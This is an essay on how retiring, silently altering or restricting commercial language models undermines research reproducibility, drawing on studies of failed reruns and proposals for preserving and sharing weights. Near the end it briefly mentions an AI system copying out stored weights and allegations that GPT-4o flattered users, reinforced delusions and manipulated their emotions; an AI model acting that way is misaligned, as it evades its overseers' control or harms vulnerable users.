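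One fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, according to the status report that Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*. At its worst it affected 16% of requests to that model, and Chauvin and colleagues note that it went undetected for weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) adds that one of the faults also affected Claude Opus 3. Willison also quotes Anthropic denying that it ever lowered quality because of demand or server load, and blaming the faults alone. A study that used Claude Sonnet 4 that August may contain answers that the same snapshot would not normally give, and the researchers had no way of knowing this at the time.

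Providers also deliberately change the system around a snapshot. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state in the 3 November entry that text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. The models' names did not change, and Anthropic's promise to keep a snapshot's weights fixed does not rule out such changes. The watermark's effect on research results is unclear, but anyone comparing answers from before and after its introduction should take it into account.

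Researchers are meanwhile losing some control over randomness. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two restrict the model's choice to the most likely tokens. Older versions of the API still accept these settings for older models, but for Claude 4.7 and later they accept only the default values. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead.

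A researcher could therefore still use an older version of the API to repeat a study of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of 0.1, but could not run the same study on the newest Claude models. Studies of those models will need more repeated runs to separate a real change from chance. Outsiders will also find it harder to check whether these models have stayed the same, because Chauvin and colleagues' newer test depends on a low-temperature setting that is no longer available.

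## What research loses when a model is retired, and whether the promises repair it

The best count of research at risk comes from medicine. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for studies published from 2022 to March 2026 that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They looked up retirement dates for the 50 models that appeared most often. These models were mentioned 8,931 times in 5,242 papers, and 77.7% of the mentions were of commercial closed models. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication or had already passed. Where a model had a retirement date, it came on average 546 days after publication (the abstract gives a median of 538).

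That share is already out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues collected their dates in July 2026, before OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in its API, so they counted neither model as at risk. Both now have a shutdown date of 14 January 2027. Adding GPT-4o's 1,302 papers and GPT-4o mini's 124 to the original 3,715 mentions gives 5,141 out of 8,931, or about 58%. The true share is somewhat lower, because papers published before 14 January 2025 fall outside the two-year window.

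Other dates in the study are too late. It gives every paper on GPT-3.5 Turbo a retirement date of 23 October 2026, but Microsoft scheduled the March and June 2023 versions of that model to retire from Azure in January 2025, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*. Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts, which rarely include the model version. They used a GPT-4o snapshot hosted on Azure to read them, and OpenAI will shut down that snapshot in its own API in January.

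### Missing code stops more reruns than missing models

The medical figures show how many papers could lose their model, but many of those papers may have been impossible to rerun anyway. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat experiments from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Few articles survived the selection:

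| Stage | Articles |
|---|---|
| Experimented with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Seemed to supply complete code and data | 18 |
| Complete enough to run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Of the 85 articles, 35 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied too little to be useful. Eight did not identify the model they had used. Among the 18 that looked promising, six had missing files, six had conflicts between software versions, and five had errors in the code. Retired models affected four or five (the paper gives both figures), and four of the five on the longer list also had other faults.

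So retirement was a minor cause of failure in this sample. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and likewise found persistent gaps in code, documentation and version records. Researchers can sometimes fill such gaps by rebuilding a missing script, finding an older software library or getting the files from the original authors, but they cannot restore a model that its provider has withdrawn.

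One of the five articles whose experiments did run had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times and got a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. The article had not named a snapshot, so they had used gpt-4-0613, and nobody can now say whether a different snapshot or a fault in the original experiment explains the gap. Another article had relied mostly on code-davinci-002, the Codex model, and the team could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

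Rerunning an experiment is cheap while its model is available. Thirty repetitions cost about $30 to $40 for each of four articles, and the translation experiment cost about $450. But four of the five repeat experiments used gpt-4-0613 or gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which have now been retired as well. Both are listed in Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

### What saved outputs can rescue

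*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how consistently language models extract the rules and conditions from a written prompt, using a commercial service that hosts open models. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models the paper names, including four of the eight it ranks.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and used them to audit the paper's conclusions. Of the seven claims and assumptions he checked, only the claim that one particular model was the least consistent remained strongly supported. The outputs could not show which model was the most consistent, although the paper's ranking had appeared to. He writes that half the paper would be unfalsifiable if he had kept only summary tables.

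The ten withdrawn models had open weights. They included Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone with suitable hardware can still download and run. Sarkar's statement that neither he nor a reviewer can query Gemma 3 any more is true only of the service he used. A rerun on downloaded weights might still give different results, because he could not verify which weights the service had been running. Even so, the loss is much smaller than it would be if the models' weights had never been released.

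Once a model is retired, researchers can reanalyze its saved outputs but can't test it on new prompts. OpenAI has retired all four snapshots in the 2023 drift study, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou published the answers they collected, so researchers can still strip the formatting marks from the saved programs and test the code again. However, the most telling criticism of the study came from testing the same snapshots on composite numbers, which is no longer possible. In October 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum asked for archived outputs from one of the four, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had received no replies a month later.

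### Should researchers replicate instead?

One could argue that losing exact reruns matters little. A finding that holds for only one model may not be worth keeping if hardly anyone will use that model in two years. A finding of lasting value should hold across models, so researchers would do better to test it on several current models than to repeat it on an old one.

This makes good sense for research on methods. The article that relied on Codex proposed adding information about a program to the prompt when asking a model to summarise code. When Angermeir and colleagues tried this on a probably newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. A programmer choosing a method today would learn more from that result than from a successful rerun on Codex.

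The argument works less well for claims about a particular model. If a study found that GPT-4o gave dangerous medical advice, testing GPT-6 would not show whether the study was right. Readers also cannot assume that an old score is a minimum that later models will exceed. Angermeir and colleagues considered treating old results this way but rejected the idea, partly because their translation scores were far below the published ones.

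Retirement also prevents new research on old models. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* gives the example of studies that compare old and new models to assess how fast AI is improving. Researchers who write a better test in 2027 will want to run it on models from 2024 and 2025 too, but they will not be able to do so for most closed models.

### The promises applied to one model

The history of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much time a provider's promises can leave for checking a paper.

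| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Date in the snapshot's name |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic lists its retirement as "not sooner than September 29, 2026" |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic announces the retirement |
| 30 November 2026 | The model retires, 61 days later |

Anthropic kept its promises about the earliest retirement date and the notice period. But suppose a research team needs ten months from its first experiment to publication. If it had started on the day the model was released, its paper would have appeared at the end of July 2026, and readers would have had four months to rerun the experiments. If it had started in January 2026, the retirement notice would have arrived while the paper was under review, and readers would have had about four weeks. In either case, the model would have been gone a year after publication, which is about when Angermeir and colleagues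 were repeating studies.

Wolfrath and colleagues' figures show that this problem varies a good deal between models:

| Model | Papers | Average days from publication to retirement | Published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 708 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 660 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 345 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 70 | 255 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 172 | 98 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 58 | 43 |

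Readers have had much more time before shutdown with OpenAI's models than with Anthropic's or Google's. But the GPT-5 figure will fall, because the search ended in March 2026 and later papers on the model will have appeared closer to its shutdown on 11 December.

Of their promises, providers have come closest to keeping that of an exact version. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer fixed snapshots, but researchers often fail to specify one in their code, as in ten of Angermeir and colleagues' 18 promising articles. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the full version name, just as clinical studies must report the lot numbers of drugs.

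Advance notice mainly helps researchers whose experiments are still running. Six months is enough to finish most data collection, and 60 days may be enough for some, provided the company keeps to its policy. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o. Notice helps readers of a published paper much less, because they need access after publication, which neither company promises for any minimum period.

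Neither company generally promises outsiders access to a model after it is retired. Claude Opus 3 is an exception, and OpenAI's offer of paid dedicated capacity applies only in some cases. A lab with a large budget might be able to negotiate access, but a reader with $30 to spend on checking a paper probably could not.

Researchers still have no independent assurance that a snapshot stays the same. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test OpenAI's claim that its snapshots are stable, but too few of the articles they studied had specified one. Once a snapshot is retired, researchers can no longer test it. Intermediaries can also make it unclear which model was used. The automation service Make told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that some existing workflows might still display the name of a retired GPT-4 model while using GPT-4.1. A researcher who relied on the displayed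 name would record the wrong model.

### What stored weights give an outsider

Anthropic's promise to store its models' weights keeps later access possible, whereas deletion would end that possibility permanently. The promise is worth having even for people who reject some of Anthropic's reasons for it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who dismisses the idea that models have morally relevant preferences but fully supports archiving the weights.

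Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but it has not promised outside researchers access, and they cannot run the weights without it. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic should arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes. Even if Anthropic brought a model back, researchers would need its old settings and surrounding software for a close rerun, and they would have to trust that the restored weights were the original ones. A provider could publish a code computed from the weights on the day of release, so that an independent inspector could later check whether the restored weights produce the same code.

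Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should not have made the promise. Companies often discover new abilities in a model months after releasing it, and one of these might be extremely dangerous. Someone could then steal the stored weights, or an AI system could copy them out. This is a good reason to make an exception for such a model, but a weak reason to delete every retired model, because a company can keep a retired model's weights offline, which it cannot do while serving the model to customers.

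### Access without publication

The easiest remedy is for researchers to save every prompt, setting and raw answer. Readers can then check the scoring and statistics without the provider's cooperation. Similar requirements already cover other kinds of data. According to Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, most grant-funded quantitative research in the natural and social sciences must now keep its data and make them available.

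Researchers can also run the same experiment on an open-weight model and keep a copy of its weights. If the effect appears in both models, readers can keep testing it after the closed one is retired. If it appears only in the closed model, they at least know which result they will have to take on trust. Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the 85 articles they examined included no comparison with an open model. They did not test whether such comparisons make research easier to replicate, so the case for including them rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

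Some research needs the closed model itself, and providers could offer access to it on request. Mowshowitz expects slower service and a few extra hurdles to make this cheaper, though he doesn't know the cost even to within a factor of ten. He still thinks access to the major models would be worth it. Researchers should be easier to accommodate than ordinary customers, because a rerun can usually wait. A provider could collect requests for a retired model, then load it for a few days each year to run them all.

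Janus, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, proposes that AI companies let a trusted third party run their old models. This would fit the purpose of research libraries, since Cohen describes preservation and access as two of their most important responsibilities. But he also reports that they already struggle with large data sets, many of which end up elsewhere. To run a model, a library would need expensive chips and the provider's software as well as storage. An independent custodian would solve more of the critics' problem than storing the weights does, because the provider would no longer decide alone who could check a result.

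### Publishing the weights of retired models

Publishing a retired model's weights would go furthest, since anyone with the hardware could then run the model indefinitely. The most persistent demand for this concerns GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a proposal that a user called BlueBeba posted on 7 October. The proposal asks OpenAI to adopt an archiving policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights, but not the training data, training methods or internal tools. OpenAI would then not have to pay to run the model.

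Most of the campaigners want GPT-4o back because they liked talking to it. A petition to keep it available had 23,930 signatures by October, while one that asked for its weights under a non-commercial research licence had 472. Research would still benefit from publication, and Elon Musk's company xAI set some precedent by publishing the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after the model's release. But xAI has not made this a general rule. Wolfrath and colleagues list Grok 2's successor, Grok 3, as a commercial model that xAI retired in May 2026.

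The commercial objection to publishing weights is that they can reveal trade secrets. Mowshowitz calls it unreasonable to ask this of Anthropic for that reason, and Janus, who wants old models kept running, agrees that companies may protect their interests. The objection presumably weakens as a model ages, but a retired model may share much of its design with its replacement.

A developer also cannot withdraw a model's weights once they are published, even if someone later finds a dangerous ability in the model, and people who hold the weights can train away its safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o was especially prone to flattering users and reinforcing delusions. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that it manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. These allegations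 are a reason to be careful about releasing GPT-4o to everyone, but they are also a reason for researchers to study it, which they could do under supervised access.

In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. It argued that OpenAI's own assessment had rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. It also asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the weights while it decides, which would reveal no trade secrets and release nothing to the public. OpenAI had not responded by 11 October, according to 量子位.
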